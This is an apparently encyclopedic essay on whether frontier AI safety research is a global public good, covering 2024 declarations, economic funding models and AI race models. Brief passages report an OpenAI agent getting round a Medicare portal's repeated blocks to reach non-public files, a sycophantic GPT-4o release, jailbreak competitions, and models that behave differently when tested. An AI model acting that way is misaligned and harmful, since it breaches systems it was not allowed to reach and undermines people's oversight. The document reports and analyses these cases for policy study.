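# Frontier AI safety research as a global public good: who should benefit, take part and pay

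## Frontier AI safety research and the claim that it is a global public good

Frontier AI safety research is work on making the most capable AI systems reliable and controllable, and on measuring their dangers. Since 2024, several scientists, officials and policy scholars have described this work, or something close to it, as a global public good, meaning roughly that people in all or most countries benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Economists expect such goods to be underfunded, so the label is also an argument for government intervention. Its scope is less clear, and people have used it to mean different things.

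### What the research consists of, and who does it

Most frontier AI safety research falls into five areas. Work on training methods changes how a model learns, for instance by having people rate its answers and pushing it towards the ones they prefer. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, and what it tends to do, such as whether it cheats when it has the chance. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it arrives at an output. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, usually with software that flags or stops suspicious actions. Incident analysis traces something that went wrong back to its cause.

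Other people divide the field differently. At a 2025 meeting in Singapore, representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined delegates from 11 governments, including China and the United States. Euronews (2025) reported that the resulting list of research priorities had three parts: assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy, and controlling them.

Much of the work happens inside frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable systems. Governments do some of it too. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to link their technical offices, and Kenya was the only African founding member. Universities and public laboratories also do a good deal of it. Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, hosted a forum in Shanghai where the Berkeley professor Dawn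 Song presented ways to steer a model by adjusting its internal activity. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab described their datasets for evaluating models that handle both images and text.

The hardware is much more concentrated than the institutes are. A UN scientific panel found that 75 percent of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters are in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Someone in Dakar or Lima who wants to study the internals of a frontier model will usually need hardware in another country, a developer's permission, or both.

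The harms cross borders more easily. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. The model was running as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and it ended up on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal blocked it several times, but it found a way round and reached files that were not public. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, so the direct damage looks small.

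The delay troubled the Australian government at least as much as the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent first got in on June 18, that OpenAI noticed during a review in August, and that on September 10 the company wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. A government taskforce, with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, is now reviewing how the country responds to such incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, is assisting a separate forensic investigation of the incident itself. OpenAI, the foreign company that built and ran the agent, is supplying technical information to support the inquiries. Australians had no say in the test that caused the breach, but they would have benefited from better monitoring of the agent without paying for it.

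### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods into four categories, based on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in a lake open to everyone |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film on a subscription service | Public good: street lighting |

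The same four categories apply at a global scale. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published in March 2025 by an Oxford-led team (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of each: a cross-border oil reserve (private), satellite networks and academic journals (club), ocean fish stocks (common), and a stable climate or the eradication of a disease (public). A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach people in all or most countries. The eradication of smallpox, for example, benefited everybody, including people in countries that had spent nothing on vaccination.

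That last feature makes such goods hard to fund. Suppose a street lamp costs 1,000 a year and is worth 100 a year to each of twenty households. Its total value to the street is 2,000, twice its cost, yet no household would buy it alone, and each does best if the neighbours pay. Benefiting from a good that others pay for without contributing is called free-riding. If enough households try it, the lamp won't be bought. Blomquist and colleagues expect the same problem with AI safety, because a company or country that spends on it bears the whole cost, while competitors who spent nothing are also protected.

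Knowledge is non-rival, since using a theorem does not use it up. But a publisher can still put it behind a paywall, which is why journals are club goods. The owners of a piece of safety research can likewise restrict access to it, and their choice partly determines whether it is a public good or a club good.

### Where the claim came from

Four declarations and advisory reports brought the phrase "global public good" into use in AI safety between July and September 2024. None of them is binding on governments.

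*AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, the earliest, came out in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its authors came from Chinese government and academic institutions. According to Blomquist and colleagues, they treated governance capability as the public good, meaning the know-how that lets a state write workable rules and coordinate them with other states. Safety was one component of this, alongside reliability and fairness. They hoped countries could learn from each other about AI as they do in aviation, where one country can learn from another's regulator without leaving that regulator worse off. Two of them, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, also appear to be co-authors of the Oxford-led paper, which makes its account of their report more trustworthy than an outsider's would be. The phrase was already being used in another sense at the same conference. Wei Kai, who directs AI research at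 a Chinese state institute, told Concordia AI's forum that independent testers provide a public good because they can lower the cost of safety for industry, which means the public that benefits is mainly companies.

In early September, Chinese and Western scientists met for three days in Venice at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), listed participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

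IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that losing control of advanced AI, or seeing someone misuse it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that because these risks are global, states should recognise AI safety as a global public good and govern the risks together. It calls for agreements on emergency preparedness, a rule that developers must make a convincing safety case before deploying models above set thresholds, and independent research, funded by many governments and philanthropists, into safety and ways of checking developers' claims. It also says states should keep safety research apart from the wider competition over AI capabilities.

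The scientists did not say exactly what "AI safety" covers when they called it a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues take it to mean safety measures, such as protocols and verification methods. That reading fits what the scientists asked for, but it weakens their argument. The inference from global risk to global public good works well for the outcome, because if nobody ever loses control of a dangerous system, everyone on Earth benefits, and no one can limit that benefit to those who paid. It works less well for the measures, because a company can keep a testing protocol private for years.

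On September 22, two weeks later, 21 researchers and policy experts signed a declaration after a meeting at UN headquarters in New York. Mila (2024), the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, names Bengio and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study as the declaration's co-sponsors. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has ten points. Most summaries, including the Oxford-led one, identify scientific understanding as the public good. The title, the closing paragraphs, and the promises of open science and of including researchers wherever they live support that reading. But the phrase appears in the third point, under the heading "Fostering AI as a global public good", where the signatories apply it to AI itself, which they want to help with health and education. Spreading AI is a different project from spreading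 knowledge of its dangers, and a government could easily pay for one while neglecting the other.

The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) came out the same month. It came from an advisory body convened by the Secretary-General, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN. In the summary, the body applies the term "global public good" to pooled scientific knowledge about AI, and proposes an international scientific panel to do the pooling. It gives even more attention to capacity, recommending a global fund and a network of centres that would offer training, computing power and data.

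They based their view partly on numbers. They compared seven prominent international non-UN initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the rest, 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the African group. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters that could train large AI models was in a developing country. The members thought every society needs enough expertise to judge a system it buys or borrows, but not that every society needs to build its own models.

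Blomquist and colleagues count this capacity among the goods the UN body had in mind. It fits the table badly because an hour on a computing cluster or of a trainer's time goes to one team or another. The non-rivalry of knowledge is therefore not a reason to pay for either, though there may be other excellent reasons to do so.

Use of the phrase has continued to change since. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, China's premier, Li Qiang, said at the 2025 Shanghai conference that AI should be an international public good, and linked this to help for poorer countries. The UN's scientific panel now exists, and all 193 member states had its first report to consider when they met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

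### Why no single description fits

The Oxford-led paper is the most careful attempt to work out what the public good is. Its 16 authors come from universities and policy institutes in several countries, including China, and one of them, Brian Tse, had signed the Manhattan Declaration. It lists seven candidates in a table. Four come from the 2024 documents: technical safety, scientific understanding, governance capabilities, and the infrastructure for developing AI. Participants at a December 2024 workshop added human agency, a commons of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. The paper concludes that no single framing captures everything and that several together would serve better.

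That conclusion rests on a distinction between a core good and the tools for providing it. A stable climate is a core good, and an agreement to cut emissions is a tool. Similarly, living in a world where AI systems stay under control could be fully public even though the tools for getting there are not. Safety research uses computing power, money and specialists' time, all of which are rival and excludable. The distinction partly supports the Venice argument, because the outcome can be a global public good even if owners decide how public the measures are. But a finance ministry can't buy "AI under control" directly. It has to choose which tools to fund, and a list of seven framings is not enough to make that choice.

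Blomquist and colleagues propose a research agenda rather than a policy, and they name three challenges that any policy would have to meet.

One challenge is accountability. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier systems may find it easier to do less. The authors suggest building responsibility from the national level up, as happened in nuclear safety, where the Three Mile Island accident changed American practice before it contributed to international standards. Another challenge is that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, which gives states a reason to keep it to themselves. The last is equity. Governments of poorer countries may believe that safety requirements would slow their development, as many of them believed about limits on emissions. If they are left out of the discussion, they could miss the near-term benefits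 of AI and have no say in its rules.

The authors also note in passing that the public goods account describes the problem as a market failure, but a rights-based account would start elsewhere. In human rights law, a rights-holder is a person, or sometimes a group, who can claim something as an entitlement rather than a favour. A duty-bearer is the party, usually a state, that the law obliges to act. Participation means people have a real say in decisions that affect them. Non-discrimination is the duty not to exclude or disadvantage people on grounds such as national origin, sex, race, disability or poverty.

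In these terms, the Australians affected by OpenAI's test, who missed out on a benefit, may have a claim, and someone may owe them an answer. International law recognises a right to share in scientific progress and its benefits. But lawyers developed the duties attached to it mostly for what a state owes the people under its authority, and frontier safety research happens in a few companies in a couple of countries. This leaves open whether duties of participation and non-discrimination can direct who benefits from that research and who pays for it.

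## Which parts of safety research can be shared by everyone

A duty to share frontier AI safety research would cover things as different as chips, methods and a lower risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that wants to keep AI agents under control buys chips, hires people and, if the work goes well, produces a method. If enough developers adopt the method, the risk of a catastrophe falls a little. Everyone benefits from that lower risk, whether or not the laboratory cares about them. Other people get the method only if the laboratory releases it, and they don't get the chips.

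### Inputs, outputs and the outcome

The table applies the two tests for a public good to each of these.

| | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| *Inputs* | | |
| Computing power | Yes. An hour on a cluster goes to one team | Yes. The owner picks the users |
| Skilled staff | Yes. A researcher's week goes to one project | Yes. The employer picks the project |
| Access to unreleased models | Partly. Copies cost little, but running them takes chips and supervision | Yes. The developer can refuse |
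| *Outputs* | | |
| Methods | No | Yes before publication, hardly at all after it |
| Evaluation suites | Partly. Test questions lose value once developers train on them | Yes, while the questions stay private |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, until someone discloses them |
| Lists of software flaws | Not among defenders, but an attacker who reads one can harm the rest | Yes, until publication |
| *Outcome* | | |
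| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No |

Most of the inputs are easy to classify, but access to an unreleased model is harder. A model is a very large file of numbers, and a copy costs little, so in principle a thousand teams could study it at once. But each team needs chips to run it, and the developer needs staff to supervise outside researchers and stop the file from leaking.

It is harder to say whether the outputs of safety research can be shared by everyone. Blomquist and colleagues think that safety knowledge often behaves like a public good. They argue that a company can use intellectual property to restrict a finding for a while, but that the finding ends up influencing the whole field, where researchers have long posted papers and code for free. That describes a lot of AI research fairly well, but it depends on researchers' habits, which companies can change. A result that stays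 in a company's internal documents helps nobody outside the company until an employee leaves or talks.

Evaluation suites, or sets of tests, become less useful if their questions and answers leak into a developer's training data, because the model can then score well without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Each careless use therefore makes the test slightly worse for everyone else, which is close to what economists mean by rivalry. The software that runs the tests doesn't have this problem, so a government could share it with everyone and still keep its test questions secret. The UK's AI Safety Institute built one such program, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in a joint trial.

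The timing of release matters most for lists of software flaws. One hospital can use a list to repair its database software without making the list less useful to other hospitals, but an attacker who reads it before the repair can do a great deal of damage. The problem is growing because AI models have helped people find more than ten times as many flaws in some critical software.

Incident reports are non-rival, and companies can easily withhold or delay them, even when the victim is a government, as in the Medicare breach.

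Only the outcome of safety research passes both tests, and it passes them more clearly when the harm prevented is a catastrophe than when it is smaller. For example, a filter that stops one company's chatbot from encouraging self-harm mainly protects that company's users.

### Why giving something away does not make it non-excludable

During the covid-19 pandemic the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that vaccines must be considered a global public good. Govind Persad of the University of Denver and Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania objected in The BMJ's *Can covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* They agreed that everyone should have access to a vaccine. But a dose given to one person can't be given to another, and a country can decide to vaccinate only its own citizens and residents, as some did. Vaccines are therefore rival and excludable, whereas the eradication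 of covid-19 would be neither.

They use a food bank to illustrate the difference between non-exclusion and non-excludability. The staff may choose to feed everyone who comes to the door, but the food is still excludable because they could turn people away. A good is non-excludable only if nobody has that choice.

Persad and Emanuel thought that people who mistakenly call vaccines a public good are likely to concentrate on making more doses and neglect where the doses go. When a good really is public, the hard part is getting someone to produce it. A country that cuts its carbon emissions, for example, helps the rest of the world without having to distribute anything. Vaccines need producing too, but then someone has to decide who gets them and deliver them.

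The same contrast applies to AI. A safety method is like the vaccine, and a lower risk of catastrophe is like eradication. A developer that posts its monitoring technique online is like the food bank, and it may keep the next technique to itself. A good deal of safety research is free today because some people have been generous or wanted the credit, and that doesn't make safety research a public good.

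Safety methods differ from vaccine doses in two ways. The first is that any number of laboratories can use a method at once, as they could a vaccine recipe. A country with too few doses could cite scarcity as a reason not to share them, but a developer can't give that reason for withholding a method. Applying the method does take engineers and computing power, which are scarce, so a laboratory with neither gets little protection from a free paper.

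Nobody can effectively withdraw a paper after thousands of people have downloaded it, so publishing a method makes it non-excludable in practice. But this happens only when someone decides to publish that particular method. Access through a developer's own servers remains excludable, because the developer can always switch it off. A government that pays for safety research and wants the world to benefit should therefore settle the terms of release before the work starts. Otherwise, a company may keep the results as a trade secret.

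### When safety work makes models more capable

Owners of safety methods have the most reason to keep them private when the methods also improve a product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers use it to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. But people also prefer answers that are correct, clear and useful, so the same training makes the model a better product.

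The overlap can also come from testing. To find out how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator has to draw out its best performance. One way is to tell it to "think step by step", an instruction that markedly improved models' results on many tasks. Some developers have since built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Sharing a technique like this to help others test for danger also gives them a way to make models more capable.

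The best-known attempt to measure how common this is, or something close to it, is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and several universities. It examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. The researchers collected scores on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. They then reduced each model's twelve scores to one "capabilities score" using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If B is the table of standardised scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for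 70.8 percent of the variation in test scores among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models.

Finally, they correlated the capabilities score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from 100 percent (the same order) to −100 percent (the reverse order). For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the team counted anything under 40 percent as low. These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

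| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
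| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company could raise its score on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another measure of the same property had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

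The study shows that more capable models get better scores on many safety tests. It doesn't show that publishing a safety method makes models more capable, which is what a government worried about sharing needs to know. A model's TruthfulQA score can go up just because the model got bigger, without any safety research. The findings have a clearer lesson for funders, who could end up subsidising ordinary product development if they pay for higher scores on the wrong benchmarks. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, and the study left out interpretability and some other areas because they had no well-established benchmarks.

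The models in the study are now more than two years old, and later developments roughly fit its results. Frontier models invent facts less often than they did, but jailbreaks and sycophancy have persisted. Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that a large competition had found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour. This evidence is only weak support, because none of it comes from re-running the study. A newer problem is that some frontier models can detect a test and behave differently during it, which makes every benchmark score harder to trust, including scores on the benchmarks with low correlations.

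### What rivals could share

Competition between states is one of the main reasons for withholding research, so it helps to ask what the United States and China could share without either regretting it. Chinese institutions have been American safety researchers' most frequent foreign partners since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of cooperating in each of four areas of work. Cooperation might advance the world's most capable systems or help a rival catch up. It might also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

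Verification appears well suited to sharing. It means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and the check can confirm the claim while revealing little else. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what inspections revealed by letting foreign aircraft photograph a country's territory only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still notice how its security works, and a partner who helps to build the checking tool could rig it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

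They were also fairly comfortable with protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or common standards for protecting a model from theft. A protocol mostly contains what all sides already know, so rivals learn little from it. The danger is more political, since states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

The team judged that infrastructure and evaluations would be harder to share. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train a dangerous model, though each country would see more of what the other was doing on it. The risk of working together on evaluations depends on what they test. Rivals could develop tests for false or biased answers together at little risk. A joint test of cyberattack skills could require one side to reveal what it knows about attacks, and a precise score for a dangerous ability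 gives a target to anyone who wants to build that ability.

These are expert judgments rather than measurements. The team didn't estimate the benefits of cooperation, and it didn't assess interpretability or new training methods. This is a large gap, because safety and capability are hardest to separate in training methods.

The scientists who met in Singapore in 2025 used a looser test. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and three others coordinated, has a category called "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. The contributors put some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations in this category, along with thresholds for when a risk becomes unacceptable. They also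 distinguished the results of dangerous-capability tests from the methods. A company that finds a new system could help criminals around the world has good reason to warn everyone, but its technique for drawing out more of the dangerous behaviour may be too sensitive to share.

When the Singapore group reconvened in May 2026, it changed the test slightly so that an area qualified if collaboration carried little risk, whether or not a developer would gain much from it. The additions included incident reporting, standards for AI agents, hardware that can prove what a chip is running without revealing a company's secrets, and filters that remove material such as bioweapon protocols from training data. The group included the filters on the grounds that no developer benefits from having that material in its data. A rival who copied a filter would get a safer model but no new abilities. The evidence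 for such filters is promising. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to later attempts to teach it that material than models protected by methods applied after training.

The Singapore lists and the study by Bucknall and colleagues reach the same conclusion about verification and standards, but the Singapore group is more hopeful about evaluations. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Mindermann, Yoshua Bengio and several others worked on both. The 2026 group also made an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which a frontier developer could try to apply to much of what it knows.

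### Openness and secrecy

The basic argument for openness is that one laboratory can use a safety method without leaving less of it for others, so when a laboratory goes without an existing method it could have used, that is a loss with no offsetting gain. Outsiders also catch mistakes that insiders miss. A developer's own safety depends partly on its competitors', because an accident at a careless laboratory can hurt people anywhere. The United States acted on similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks that prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated without authorisation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

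The argument for secrecy is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. A laboratory that wrongly withholds a method can publish it next year, but it can't take back a published technique that makes models better at cyberattacks. For elicitation techniques and powerful training methods, this argument may well be decisive. But withholding research can also cause permanent harm, through accidents in the meantime that publication could have prevented.

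Most of the other reasons for secrecy apply to only part of a piece of research, or only for a time. A list of flaws is dangerous until people have installed the fixes. The program that runs a test can be published even if the questions need protecting. So it seems reasonable to publish by default and ask anyone who wants an exception to say which part is dangerous and for how long. Commercial advantage is a different kind of reason, but a company can easily present it as a security concern, and outsiders can't check without seeing the material. Whether human rights law accepts security or commercial advantage as a reason for secrecy is a separate question.

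Some arrangements fall between publishing and withholding. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a "double-blind" evaluation, in which outside testers never see the model's weights and the developer never sees the exact tests. This keeps the model private and the test questions fresh, and the public could still get a result that the developer didn't write. Engineers already know that such systems are possible, but someone still has to build them, and the developer has to give the testers access.

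## Why separate actors fund too little safety research

Economists have a rule for how much spending on a public good is enough. They can also work out how much self-interested actors would pay without an agreement, which is sometimes more than zero.

### The efficient amount and what actors would pay alone

The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the rule in a 1954 paper, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Samuelson later traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. When people buy bread, each of them can stop at the loaf that is worth just what it costs. With a public good, one more unit is worth the sum of what it is worth to each person, and the supply is efficient when that sum equals the cost of the unit:

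MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning the value to them of one more unit. MC is the marginal cost of that unit. Someone who decides alone compares this cost with only their own benefit, rather than the sum of everyone's benefits, and so stops funding too early.

In an invented example, three blocs of countries, A, B and C, spend a total of G billion dollars on safety research. The next dollar is worth 2 × (1 − G/100) dollars to A, 1.2 × (1 − G/100) to B and 0.8 × (1 − G/100) to C. The value falls as G rises because researchers do the most useful work first. The next dollar is worth 4 × (1 − G/100) dollars to the three blocs together, which equals one dollar when G is 75, so the joint optimum is 75 billion dollars.

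If each bloc decides for itself, A keeps paying until another dollar of funding is worth only a dollar to A, which happens when 2 × (1 − G/100) = 1, or G = 50. At that point, another dollar would be worth 60 cents to B and 40 cents to C, so neither adds anything, even though that dollar would be worth two dollars to the three blocs together.

| Bloc | Benefit when G = 50 | Payment | Net gain | Benefit if G were 75 |
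|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 50 | 25 | 93.75 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 45 | 56.25 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 37.5 |

Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to provide some of it even if that member has to bear the whole cost. Bloc A makes this group privileged, so free-riding cuts spending by a third but doesn't end it. Free-riding also leaves A, which values the research most, with the smallest net gain, a pattern that Olson described as the small exploiting the great.

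The result depends on A being a single bloc. If A were four separate countries that each valued the next dollar at 0.5 × (1 − G/100), none of them would pay anything. Only B would pay, and it would stop at about 17, while the joint optimum would still be 75.

Unconditional contributions from the smaller blocs may not help much either. If B gives 10, A can cut its own spending to 40 and the total stays at 50, so B has in effect given the money to A. But a bargain could work. Going from 50 to 75 costs 25 and brings A only 18.75, so A won't do it alone. B and C would gain another 18.75 between them, so they could cover A's 6.25 shortfall and still benefit overall. How they should divide the cost is a separate question.

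The rule measures benefits by what people would pay, which gives the rich more weight, and human rights scholars object to that. It also assumes that raising the money does no economic damage. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) limits the rule to taxes that don't distort people's choices, such as how much they work. If raising each dollar cost the economy $1.25, the joint optimum in the example would fall to about 69. A would stop at 37.5, a larger drop, so the gap would grow.

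### What developers gain from safer products

The blocs in the example pay only to lower a risk they share. Companies have another reason to spend on safety research, because some of it improves their products. Suppose each dollar also earned the bloc that spent it 25 cents through better products. A would keep spending up to 62.5 and the joint optimum would rise to 81.25, so the gap would narrow from 25 to just under 19.

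In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, made an early attempt to assess how strong such incentives are. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, starts with industries in which companies do invest in safety. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another one, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. If everyone had perfect information and markets worked well, companies would invest the right amount.

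Askell and her colleagues thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network and work out how likely it is to fail. The harm can also fall on people who never bought the product. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Unless the law makes a company pay for harm to bystanders, protecting them earns it very little. The analysis is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and her colleagues said they didn't find this plausible, since the people who run AI companies and work in them care about the effects of their products.

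A newer model, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), shows that a problem can arise even where the private returns are fairly good. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier decides how much safety training to do, each agency negotiates a fee, and then the agencies do extra training of their own and compete for customers. The agencies invest in this training because a chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking costs them money. They generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes sales from its rivals.

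The supplier may invest too little in safety training because the training helps every agency at once, while the fees it negotiates return only part of that value. This is a small version of the public goods problem within a single supply chain. A legal minimum raises the level of safety in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy considered only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. Customers notice those errors, but they are much less likely to notice whether a developer has studied how its next model might escape control. Developers seeking profit will therefore probably put more money into reducing ordinary errors and less into studying loss of control.

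### How a race changes the incentives

Competition encourages safety when customers can see it, but it also discourages delay. A developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers, staff or investors to a rival that didn't. Askell and colleagues argued that companies could therefore all end up with riskier systems than they wanted. They noted that this depends on being first bringing at least a moderate advantage, and that in many industries followers do better because they can copy the leader's research. They also argued that cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, share large gains from it and large losses from its failure, risk little if a rival cheats, and gain little from cheating themselves.

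Economists have since modeled this argument formally. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain number of firms, the race continues even though each firm expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. The reason, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

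In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of disaster if there are few firms but raises it if there are many. A government that subsidised developers to encourage safety research could therefore increase the risk in an industry with many firms.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are somewhat more hopeful. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government help. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time once either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, but not before. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, endless racing can't be an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. In between, either racing or restraint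 can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

A simplified version of their model shows what the firms leave out. Let the chance of disaster be a constant λ per year whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge. If two evenly matched firms race, their profits grow at a rate m. If they keep level with safety knowledge, their profits grow at only g × m. As a pair they do better by racing whenever

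λ < (1 − g) × m

With m at 10 percent and g at one half, the firms would prefer to race whenever the annual risk is below 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general, even firms that cooperated perfectly with each other could accept a danger that the public wouldn't, because their lost profits would be a small part of the harm from a disaster.

Faster safety progress raises g and makes restraint easier to sustain, so safety research can change how firms behave as well as what they know. But a race is still possible, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

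In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the length and risk of a race between three labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs would reach that point in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1 percent.

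The difference in risk has two causes. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which is the public goods problem, and each lab wants to win a commercial prize. The prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75. These shares are illustrative, because the 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize so that the labs would race as fast as the scenario assumed.

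Still, if Gan is roughly right, more money for safety research would solve only part of the problem. Labs in the model start by giving 5 percent of their computing power to safety. Raising that to 25 percent at every lab lowers the risk from 75 percent to just 53.6 percent. This result relies heavily on assumed diminishing returns, with five times the computing power making safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If research responds better to money than that, the risk would fall further. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

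Most of these models are more informative about speed than about research budgets. Gan holds the share of computing power for safety fixed unless a rule changes it, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two equal players, also takes the rate of safety learning as given. Only Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues let firms choose between speed and safety, and they reach a bleak conclusion about that choice.

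Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but it raised the chance that they would suffer a setback if they won or tied. This chance could reach at most 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

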